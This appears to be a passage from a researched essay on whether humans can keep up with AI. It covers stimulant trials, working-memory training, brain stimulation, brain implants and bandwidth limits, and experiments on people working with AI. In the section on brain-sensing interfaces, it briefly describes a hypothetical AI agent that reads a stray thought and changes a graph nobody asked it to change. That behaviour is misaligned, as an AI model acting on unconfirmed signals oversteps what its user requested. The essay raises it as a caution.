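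In a knapsack problem, a person chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, and the choices are a 6 kg item worth £66 and two 5 kg items worth £50 each. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, which are worth £100 together. The obvious method, starting with the item worth most per kilogram, gives only £66 because nothing else fits with the 6 kg item. The trial's problems had 10 or 12 items, and 12 items allow 4,096 combinations, so trying them all was impractical.

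The volunteers found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change this. But they packed slightly less valuable bags with the drugs than with the placebo, even though they worked harder. With methylphenidate, they took about 29 seconds longer and moved items in or out of the bag about six more times. With d-amphetamine, they took about 19 seconds longer and made about seven more moves. Modafinil's increases were smaller and could have been due to chance. With methylphenidate, volunteers spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest with the placebo.

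Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort by the average value gained per move, which fell with all three drugs. Some of that fall is just arithmetic, because the bag starts empty and the average is therefore the final value divided by the number of moves. Extra moves lower it even if the person is thinking as well as before. Better evidence of a drop in quality comes from the first full bag that each volunteer packed, which had fewer items in common with the best solution when they had taken a drug. The volunteers therefore seem to have searched less systematically from the start.

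People who did better than average with the placebo tended to do worse than average with each drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's quality of effort with the placebo and with a drug ranged from −0.21 for d-amphetamine to −0.55 for modafinil. Measurement noise alone would push the correlation towards zero, not below it. If this result holds up, these drugs are a particularly poor way to keep people's abilities close to AI's, because they would most impair the people who are best at the task.

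The volunteers also took standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and self-control. Neither their scores on these tests nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect a person's performance on the knapsack problems. The meta-analyses rely on tests of the same kind, which is a reason for caution about their findings. But Bowman and colleagues had no specific hypotheses in advance and chose their statistical models by how well they fitted the data, so their results need replication too.

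Battleday and Brem's idea that modafinil helps more on complex tasks therefore has mixed support. Chess players may have benefited from thinking longer because years of practice had taught them what to look for. The knapsack volunteers had no such experience and spent the extra time moving items around. But the trials also used different doses, so experience may not explain the difference.

### The drift-diffusion model

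Modafinil slowed people's responses in other studies too. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* describes an early trial in which one dose improved planning and visual memory but lengthened response times on several tests, though later results don't all fit this pattern. *Modafinil Increases the Latency of Response in the Hayling Sentence Completion Test* reports another trial, in which people took longer to supply the last word of a sentence after taking the drug.

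A slower person may be thinking more carefully or just less efficiently. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, can be used to tell the two apart. It describes mathematically how a person gathers evidence until it reaches the threshold for a decision.

Suppose someone has to judge whether most of the dots on a screen are moving left or right. Her evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She answers "right" when the total reaches a and "left" when it reaches −a. If the noise has a standard size of 1, then

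chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases.

| | Threshold (a) | Rate (v) | Correct | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Lower threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| Higher threshold | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 1.36 seconds |
| Faster evidence | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.60 seconds |
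| Slower evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 80% | 0.86 seconds |

Lowering the threshold makes her much faster but more than doubles her errors, while raising it makes her more accurate but slower. She can improve both speed and accuracy only by gathering evidence faster.

As the researchers interpret them, the chess players' results resemble the row with the higher threshold. The knapsack volunteers took longer and did slightly worse, which looks more like the last row. The comparison is loose, because neither team fitted the model to its data and choosing a chess move is much more complicated than choosing between two answers. But it shows why a drug that slows people down could either improve or worsen their performance.

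A drug that did speed up the gathering of evidence would be valuable. In the model, accuracy depends only on a multiplied by v, so if v rose by 20%, she could lower her threshold by a sixth and still be right 88% of the time. Her average decision time would fall from 0.76 to 0.53 seconds, making her 1.44 times as fast, because the time needed at a fixed accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of v. If all her work consisted of such decisions and the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, this speedup would be worth about two months of AI progress. No stimulant has shown such an effect on complex work.

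### Training working memory

Training would be more attractive than drugs if practising one task could make people better at reasoning in general. In 2008, the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that it could. They trained young adults on the dual n-back task, in which a square appears at changing positions on a screen while a voice reads out letters. Trainees press a key whenever the position or the letter matches the one a given number of steps earlier, such as three, and that number goes up as they improve.

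The trainees practised about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days. Before and after the training, they took a test that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. They improved by about 0.65 SD, compared with about 0.25 SD for people who had no training. Those who trained for more days gained more. If gains on that test translated fully into IQ, the difference of 0.4 SD would be worth six IQ points.

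The trial had serious weaknesses. The untrained group did nothing between the two tests, so the trainees may have improved because they expected to or felt more committed to the experiment. The researchers also shortened the time limit, so the gain may have been in speed alone. The tests used only one kind of puzzle, which is a poor measure of general intelligence.

Thomas Redick and his colleagues published a stricter study in 2013. They compared dual n-back training with no training and with an equal amount of practice at finding a target among other shapes on a screen, and measured the results with many tests. The n-back group became much better at the n-back task, but their intelligence scores did not improve more than those of the other groups.

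Reviewers who combined such trials at first disagreed. Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found an average gain on reasoning tests of 0.24 SD, equivalent to between three and four IQ points. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) published a much larger analysis, with 145 comparisons from 87 publications on many kinds of working-memory training. They found that training improved performance on other working-memory tests, at least for a short time. But when the control group had also done some kind of training, they found no convincing evidence of far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the trained one, such as reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

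They also found that studies with larger gains in working memory didn't have larger gains in far transfer. If better working memory caused better reasoning, one would expect those studies to have larger gains in both. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and their colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training and reached the same conclusion. Once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results, far transfer was about zero.

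The trials also can't refute the theory that working memory produces general intelligence. The trainees may have learned tricks that help with many memory tests, as S.F. did when he learned to store digits as running times, without being able to hold any more in mind. Someone who practises n-back might learn to rehearse the letters in groups of three, which would help with other lists of letters but not with a legal argument. If the trainees only learned such tricks, the training didn't enlarge their working memory, and nobody has yet tested what a larger one would do.

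Training still helps people improve at the particular thing they practise. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil are no more effective than computer training, exercise and sleep.

### Stimulating the brain through the skull

Non-invasive brain stimulation changes brain activity from outside the head. In transcranial direct current stimulation, a device passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp, usually for about 20 minutes. Alternating current stimulation uses a current that reverses many times a second to try to strengthen one of the brain's own rhythms. Magnetic stimulation sends pulses from a coil held near the head. In a typical trial, the control group wears the same equipment but gets little or no stimulation.

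Jared Horvath and his colleagues (2015) combined studies that gave healthy adults a single session of brain stimulation with a steady electric current, and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Critics objected that the analysis included too few studies of each outcome to detect small effects. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with early reports of dramatic gains.

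Alternating currents have had better results. Shrey Grover and his colleagues (2023) combined 102 studies with almost 2,900 participants, including older people and people with psychiatric conditions, and found small to moderate improvements in working memory, long-term memory, attention and reasoning. An improvement in reasoning would matter most here, because it might be a general enhancement. But in a well-known alternating-current experiment by Emiliano Santarnecchi and his colleagues (2013), healthy volunteers solved difficult shape puzzles faster without solving more of them correctly, so the gain, though useful, may have been only in speed.

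There are also physical reasons for doubt. Mihály Vöröslakos and his colleagues (2018) took measurements on human cadavers and found that the scalp and skull diverted about three quarters of the current away from the brain. Electrodes inside the skull avoid this problem but require surgery. Many people can also feel the current tingling on their scalp, so they may guess whether they are getting the real treatment.

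Brain stimulation that improves one ability may impair another. Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh (2013) had 19 volunteers learn an invented set of number symbols over six days. Stimulating an area towards the back of the head helped them learn the symbols faster, but made them worse at using the symbols automatically. Stimulating an area at the front had the opposite effects. The experiment was small, but a study that measured only learning would have missed this trade-off.

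### What the chess result means on the Elo scale

Chess ratings make it possible to compare the stimulants' apparent benefit with the distance between people and machines. The Elo system predicts a player's average score from the difference in rating:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Two equal players each expect 0.5 points a game. A player who scores 0.55 against the same opponent must be stronger by

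d = 400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points.

Loria quotes the same figure from the researchers, who estimated that it would lift a player from about 5,000th in the world to about 3,500th. The figure applies only to the analysis that corrects for time trouble. Over all the games, a score 6 to 8% higher than 0.5 would be worth 21 to 28 rating points, and that difference might be due to chance.

Magnus Carlsen, long the highest-rated human chess player, has a rating of about 2840. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, has a rating of about 3650 on CCRL, a widely used list of engine ratings. The difference of about 810 points is only a rough guide to the gap between them, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other engines. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings in the same pool. If CCRL's organisers added 500 points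 to every engine's rating, the list's predictions would stay the same, but Stockfish would appear to be much further ahead of Carlsen.

If the rating difference is taken at face value, Carlsen could expect to score about 0.94 points in 100 games against Stockfish without engine help. An extra 35 rating points would raise this to about 1.14, or roughly one more draw in every 240 games. Even this small gain assumes that a drug would help him as much as it seemed to help club players, who had more room to improve.

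The drug would have made the gap about 4% smaller. Stockfish's next 35-point gain on human players would cancel that benefit. Carlsen would need about 23 improvements of that size to match Stockfish, and the gains from several weak methods don't simply add together.

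## Implants and brain-computer interfaces

Electrodes inside the skull avoid the loss of current that weakens stimulation through the scalp, and they can record brain activity in much more detail. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Nearly everyone with an implanted BCI has paralysis, epilepsy or a similar condition, but some companies that build these implants also hope to help healthy people keep up with AI.

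### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 (Vance, *The Merge*). Two years later, he said its long-term purpose was a high-bandwidth link to the brain, so that "we can be symbiotic with AI". Bandwidth is the amount of information a link carries per second, and Musk thought fingers carry too little. Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote his remarks in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to dispute them.

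The argument assumes that people have far more in mind than they can type or say. *Brain Computer Symbiosis* compares a person working with a computer to a factory, whose output depends on its slowest machine. The slowest part is the connection between person and computer, which carries about 1 to 50 bits a second. A faster connection should therefore make them more productive together.

Neuralink's current work is more modest. A robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the part of a paralysed person's brain that controls the hands and arms, and software turns the activity there into cursor movements. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements, dates the first implant to January 2024 and reports 21 participants two years later.

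By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 people. It announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. The participants will be people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Silverman cautions in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) that the permission is for a trial and that the implant remains experimental.

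Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from investors, including OpenAI. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company hopes to eventually combine biological intelligence with AI and is thinking "in decades rather than years". Neuralink had raised $650 million in June 2025 at a $9 billion valuation.

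Merge Labs wants to avoid putting devices into brain tissue. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, its founders said they would start by using ultrasound to detect the behaviour of neurons, and using proteins to strengthen the neurons' signals. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* that AI could work out what a person intends from limited, noisy signals.

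Altman wrote in 2017 that people and machines were already merging through phones, social media and search engines. On that view, a brain implant would improve a link that people already have, so its value depends on how much more information it could carry.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys information at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. They calculate a person's rate from the number of different outcomes the person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

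An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word, her rate is

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit per character = 10 bits a second.

A character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits, but anyone who reads "the train is now leaving the stati" knows what comes next. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when they copy random characters, although their fingers are as quick as before.

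Other tasks hardly involve the fingers. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the champion Tommy Cherry inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible positions, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister used results like these to answer the objection that fingers are the bottleneck.

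The light receptors in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so people use only a tiny fraction of what they see. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, no matter how many electrodes he had, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

Ten bits a second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own list goes up to 45 bits a second for reading and 50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what the researcher counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) estimates speech at about 39 bits a second counted by sounds and 13 counted by words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable their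 stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated that the mental processes that direct attention handle only 3 to 4 bits a second.

Critics have objected to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to walk or recover from a trip would raise the rate enormously (Zimmer, 2024). But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

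Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, replied in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision is worth one bit, but the player also has to find the animal, aim, and correct the throw while making it. Angle argues that these actions are part of the player's experience, and that a sighted person wouldn't trade seeing the world for a spoken description of it.

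That is a good reason to build better implants for blind or paralysed people, but it doesn't help Musk's argument much. Angle even accepts that the body could carry more information than people's decisions seem to contain. Just 14 groups of joints, each switching among ten positions ten times a second, could signal 465 bits a second.

A more serious gap is that all these measurements depend on behaviour. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) acknowledges that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, and that its size is an open empirical question. Zheng and Meister offer Twenty Questions as evidence about pure thought. A player can pick one of about a million things in a few seconds, which is 20 bits. But this counts only the thing she chose, though she may have considered and rejected several others.

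Jiang doubts that a hidden stream could be orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. This may be because mammals' muscles work at similar speeds, and a brain's commands are useful only if they arrive when the muscles can use them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador goes further in Scientific American, suggesting that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get past the limit. But nobody knows what causes the limit, so it is too early to rule out changing it.

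### Speech and cursor implants

A speech implant records activity in the brain area that controls the mouth and throat while a person tries to talk. Software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model finds the most likely words. In 2023, Francis Willett and his colleagues used this method with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS. She reached 62 words a minute, though about 24% of the words were wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

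This is 3.4 times as fast as the previous record, according to Scimex's *New records in brain-computer interfaces set*. Physics World's *Mental handwriting brain computer interface turns neural signals into text* reports that a person set that earlier record, 90 characters a minute, by imagining writing letters by hand. A second team, using electrodes on the surface of the brain, reached 78 words a minute in 2023.

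Nicholas Card and his colleagues (2024) built a slower but far more accurate system. They implanted 256 electrodes in a 45-year-old man with ALS, and the system got 97.5% of his words right over more than eight months. He used it for over 248 hours, conversing at about 32 words a minute. In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and her colleagues gave the same man a synthetic voice that responded almost immediately, which let him change his intonation and sing simple melodies.

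| Activity | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, implant | 18 |
| Conversation, speech implant (Card and colleagues) | 32 |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink implant | up to 40 |
| Typing, average volunteer | 51 |
| Attempted speech, implant (Willett and colleagues) | 62 |
| Attempted speech, surface electrodes | 78 |
| Typing, expert | 120 |
| Speaking clearly to an audience | 160 |
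| Silent reading of English non-fiction | about 240 |

Some implants now let people communicate faster than an average typist can type, but none is as fast as ordinary speech. A device that produces 32 accurate words a minute is a great improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person who used it instead of talking would communicate at a fifth of their normal speed.

Cursor implants have come closer to healthy performance. According to Neuralink figures reported by Tesla Mag, people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, several implant participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Suppose a screen shows a grid of 1,024 squares and one lights up. A correct click is worth 10 bits, so a person who makes one a second scores 10 bits a second. The lit square shows her where to click, so the task takes good control but very little thought.

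Scores from different pointing tests aren't directly comparable. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only about 5 to 6 bits a second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for the Brainfingers headband. If that result is typical, companies that hope to avoid implants will need to make their devices much faster.

Better software may help. In October 2026, Neuralink claimed a new performance record after training its software on 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The article gives no figure for the record, but it describes an experiment in which Neuralink moved a model from one participant to another and kept 99% of its parameters fixed. The model still performed better than the second person's existing system.

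Language models produce text much faster than any of these people. Speeds vary with the model and hardware, but 100 tokens a second is ordinary for a commercial system. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 4,500 words a minute. That is 88 times as fast as an average typist and 28 times as fast as a speaker. A company can also run many copies of a model at once.

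But words per minute don't measure thought. A model can produce 4,500 words in support of a wrong answer, and a mathematician may spend a year on a one-page proof. Angle makes a similar point about bits with the example of Hamlet, who spends a whole soliloquy on a yes-or-no question. Language models also write out much of the reasoning that a person would do silently, so some of their extra words are ones a person wouldn't say.

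Reading is slow too. A person reading at 240 words a minute needs almost 19 minutes to read what the model writes in one minute, and longer if she also has to check it. An implant that helps her send instructions doesn't speed up the reading or the checking.

Suppose an office worker spends one hour of an eight-hour day typing at 51 words a minute. At speaking speed, which she could reach with a microphone instead of an implant, she would need only 19 minutes. By Amdahl's law, her work as a whole would go about 1.09 times as fast, which offsets about two weeks of AI progress at a four-month doubling time.

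### Implants for memory

Other implants try to improve memory. Robert Hampson and his colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to find the source of their seizures. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded how neurons fired when the patient remembered correctly. They built a mathematical model that predicted this pattern from activity earlier in the same circuit, then stimulated the neurons with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new images.

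Short-term memory improved by 37%, and recognition of the images in a later test by 35%. These percentages are relative to the patients' usual performance. If someone usually recognized 50 images out of 100, a 35% improvement would raise this to about 67 or 68.

A follow-up by Brent Roeder and colleagues (2024) had more mixed results. They tried a simpler method in 14 patients, stimulating the brain with patterns associated with categories such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, with improvements outnumbering impairments by almost two to one. Results were better among patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

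Youssef Ezzyat and his colleagues (2018) tested a device that stimulated the brain only when it detected activity that usually preceded forgetting. They trained its software separately for each of 25 epilepsy patients, who studied lists of words and later tried to recall them. Stimulating the side of the temporal lobe, a region behind the ear, improved recall by 15%. A person who usually remembered 4 words from a list of 12 would remember about 4.6.

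The timing of stimulation seems to matter a great deal. In a 2016 study of 49 patients, Joshua Jacobs and his colleagues found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region regardless of the brain's state impaired memory. In 2023 Michael Kahana and his colleagues used timed stimulation to improve word recall by 19% in eight patients with brain injuries.

These experiments make a memory prosthesis plausible, but they provide little evidence about healthy people. Epilepsy and brain injury often damage memory, and Ezzyat's device helps when memory is about to fail, so someone whose memory fails less often probably has less to gain. The studies also did not show that patients became better at unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, so the gains count as narrow. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison with the gains that Dresler's beginners made from the method of loci, but practice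 is a better first choice than surgery for a healthy person who wants to memorise lists.

### Screens, keyboards and the brain's own format

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an implant for loading knowledge into the brain would have to compete with screens, which already deliver information from the internet to a visual system that is good at taking in words. To be faster than reading, the implant would have to fit new material into the person's existing thoughts, skills and unstated beliefs, and scientists are far from knowing the brain's "data format" for these. Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are likewise hard to beat for output.

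A student could have every sentence of an organic chemistry textbook in her head and still not know how to plan a synthesis. She has to connect the reactions with one another and with what she already knows. If most of her time goes into making those connections, delivering the sentences faster would save her little time.

Jiang has a similar objection to uploading physical skills. A pianist's brain activity suits the pianist's own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. If an implant reproduced that activity in someone with shorter fingers, her fingers would land in the wrong places. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning by providing richer feedback, but the learner would still need to practise. He leaves open whether engineers could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

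BCI researchers can argue with good reason that they don't need to decipher the format first, because the brain can partly adapt to an implant's signals. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through at most about 22 electrodes, in place of thousands of sensory cells. The result sounds strange at first, but many recipients learn to understand speech. Zheng and Meister are pessimistic about retinal implants, whose recipients had all remained legally blind, but a newer device has done better. Frank Holz and his colleagues (2025) reported that a year after surgery it had meaningfully improved the vision of 26 of 32 patients with a common form of blindness in old age.

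Brains don't adapt to every format equally well. Patrick Sadtler and his colleagues (2014) trained monkeys to move a cursor with activity in the motor cortex, then changed how that activity moved the cursor. The monkeys adapted within hours when the new mapping used patterns their neurons already tended to produce, but had much more trouble when it required new ones. Emily Oby and her colleagues (2019) later found that monkeys could learn new patterns over several days. This supports the view that brains can learn a device's format. But moving a cursor and hearing speech are much simpler than acquiring a theory of chemistry, and nobody has written anything like that into a brain.

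Angle argues that detailed recordings can still be necessary for output, even though people make decisions at a low rate. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Jiang agrees that an implant may have to record an enormous amount of neural activity to recover a few bits reliably. More electrodes can therefore make communication more accurate, even if they never make it much faster than speech.

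The most promising reply is that an implant could pick up things people don't normally type. A recording might reveal that someone is confused, has noticed an error or is about to choose an option, and an AI system could act on this before the person types or says anything. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026), who now works at the start-up Conduit, imagines looking at a graph while wearing a sensor band. The software detects confusion about the labels and asks an AI agent to fix them. Bashkansky predicts that AI will then feel like an extension of the person instead of a colleague she struggles to keep up with.

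That would be a real saving, but a passing thought isn't always a request. In Bashkansky's example, a brief thought about the next day's lunch leads an agent to update a graph that nobody asked it to change. Jiang points out that the brain prepares words and actions that a person then rejects, so the user must be able to confirm what she means. Confirming takes time, and an implant that detects more possible messages gives her more to confirm.

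Erin Kunz and her colleagues (2025) decoded, with up to 74% accuracy, sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying. To protect private thoughts, they also tested a system that stayed locked until the user imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The password prevents accidental transmission while the system is locked, but once it is unlocked, the user still has to distinguish what she is thinking from what she wants to say.

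If AI gets better at guessing what people want, people may need less bandwidth to tell it, because ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 proposals. They could make that choice with a mouse, but choosing well would still require understanding the proposals.

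## People working with AI: experiments and workplace data

People already choose among an AI system's proposals every day, without an implant. AI tools are narrow enhancements that work from outside the head, and no other narrow enhancement has more users, except perhaps caffeine. They can draft a letter in seconds, supply a drug name the user has forgotten, or point out that a column of figures doesn't add up. Erler and Müller list AI advisers for shopping, medical diagnosis and personal finance, and think their range may widen as the technology develops.

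People usually do better with an AI tool than without one, but to keep up with AI, they have to do at least as well with the tool as it would do alone.

### When a person improves an AI system's answers

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and a person answers 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to fail on a question the system gets wrong than on any other. Out of 100 questions, the average result is:

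| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI system right | 63 | 27 |
| AI system wrong | 7 | 3 |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the system or herself would get 97 questions right, missing only the 3 that both get wrong. In practice, the person compares the system's answer with her own and decides. If she corrects 30% of the system's errors, gaining 3 questions, but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, losing 9, she scores 84. That is much better than the 70 she would have scored alone, but lower than the 90 the system would have scored without her.

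In general, if the system's accuracy is a, and the person corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, then

accuracy together = a + c(1 − a) − sa.

This is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the system is right 90% of the time, she must correct its errors at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils its right answers. In other words, more than half of the results she changes must improve. In the example, only 3 of the 12 results she changes improve.

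Better AI makes the condition harder to meet.

| Accuracy of AI system | Ratio c/s she must exceed | Limit on right answers spoiled, if she corrects 30% of errors | Gain from perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 12.9% | 21 points |
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% | 14 points |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% | 7 points |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% | 0.7 points |

A person whose abilities stay the same has less to add with each new model. Making her more accurate doesn't help much. If a pill raised her own accuracy from 70% to 80%, their combined accuracy would rise only from 97% to 98%, even if she always chose correctly between her answer and the system's. She would gain more from better judgment about when to trust the system. If she still corrected 30% of its errors but changed only 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, their combined accuracy would rise from 84% to about 92%.

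She can also check fewer answers. Suppose the system has low confidence in 20 of its 100 answers, and gets 12 of those right, along with 78 of the other 80. If she reviews only the 20, with the same habits as before, she corrects 2.4 errors on average and spoils 1.2 right answers, which raises the total from 90 to 91.2. Her checking now helps a little, although checking everything did harm, provided the system's low confidence is a reliable sign of error.

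A person working with an AI system can always match its accuracy by accepting all its answers, but then she contributes nothing, and the system could work faster without waiting for her.

### What the experiments found

In most experiments, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. On average, people with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone and 0.23 SD worse than the better of the two.

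The results depended largely on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 SD on average. When the AI system was better, the combination did 0.54 SD worse than the AI system. One team tested both situations with the same interface and equally accurate AI. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the figures were 81%, 73%, and 90%.

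The system was equally accurate at both tasks, so to improve on it people needed the same ratio of corrections to spoiled answers in each, about 2.7. They reached that ratio on the bird task but not on the review task. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed explanation that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

Combinations of people and AI showed a loss on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, but seemed to show a small gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only experiments from 2022 and 2023, possibly because newer AI was easier to work with.

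The follow-up didn't support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI did 0.53 SD better than people alone. That is more than twice the average effect of methylphenidate on laboratory tests, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. But people with AI did 0.35 SD worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, a somewhat larger loss than in the earlier analysis. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20 SD.

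The 0.35 figure rests on 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI system alone. AI agents also did nearly all of the review, from finding papers to extracting numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. Small experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which may mean that some experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. The review therefore probably slightly overstates how much AI helps people. Its finding that people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone is less likely to be affected, since the same test found no clear sign of bias there.

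Combinations of a person and an AI system did better when the two handled different parts of the work, but the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways that could explain the result.

### Doctors who overrule good advice

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a general version of the condition and applies it to seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's opinion and then made a final decision. The paper's counts give the ratio of corrections to spoiled answers in each study, which can be compared with the ratio the doctors needed.

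| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 2.7 | 7.6 |
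| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 3.5 | 7.7 |

Doctors using the AI system's advice outperformed the system alone in only three of the seven studies, the same three in which doctors without the advice were already at least slightly better than the system. The largest gain came from the smallest study, which had seven orthopaedists and twelve X-rays. In five of the studies, including all four that showed no gain over the system, the researchers simulated the AI system's advice, so doctors might respond differently to a real product.

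Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the failures came mostly from doctors rejecting correct AI advice, rather than from the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. The knee specialists stuck to their own wrong diagnosis against the system's correct one 238 times, but gave up a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one only 21 times. The other three failures show the same pattern. These doctors would have done better to override the system less often. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice.

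### Shared errors

The 97% in the opening example assumed independent errors, but real errors overlap because some cases, such as a blurred scan, are hard for everyone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on knowledge, long documents and detecting deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 members of the public. The model got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for people when several of them voted on each question.

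If people and the model had made errors independently, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of the questions. The actual share was 8.9%, so even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The best method that Xu and colleagues tried reached 69.3%, a gain too small for their study to distinguish from chance. It used the model's stated confidence to decide when to ask a person, but the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

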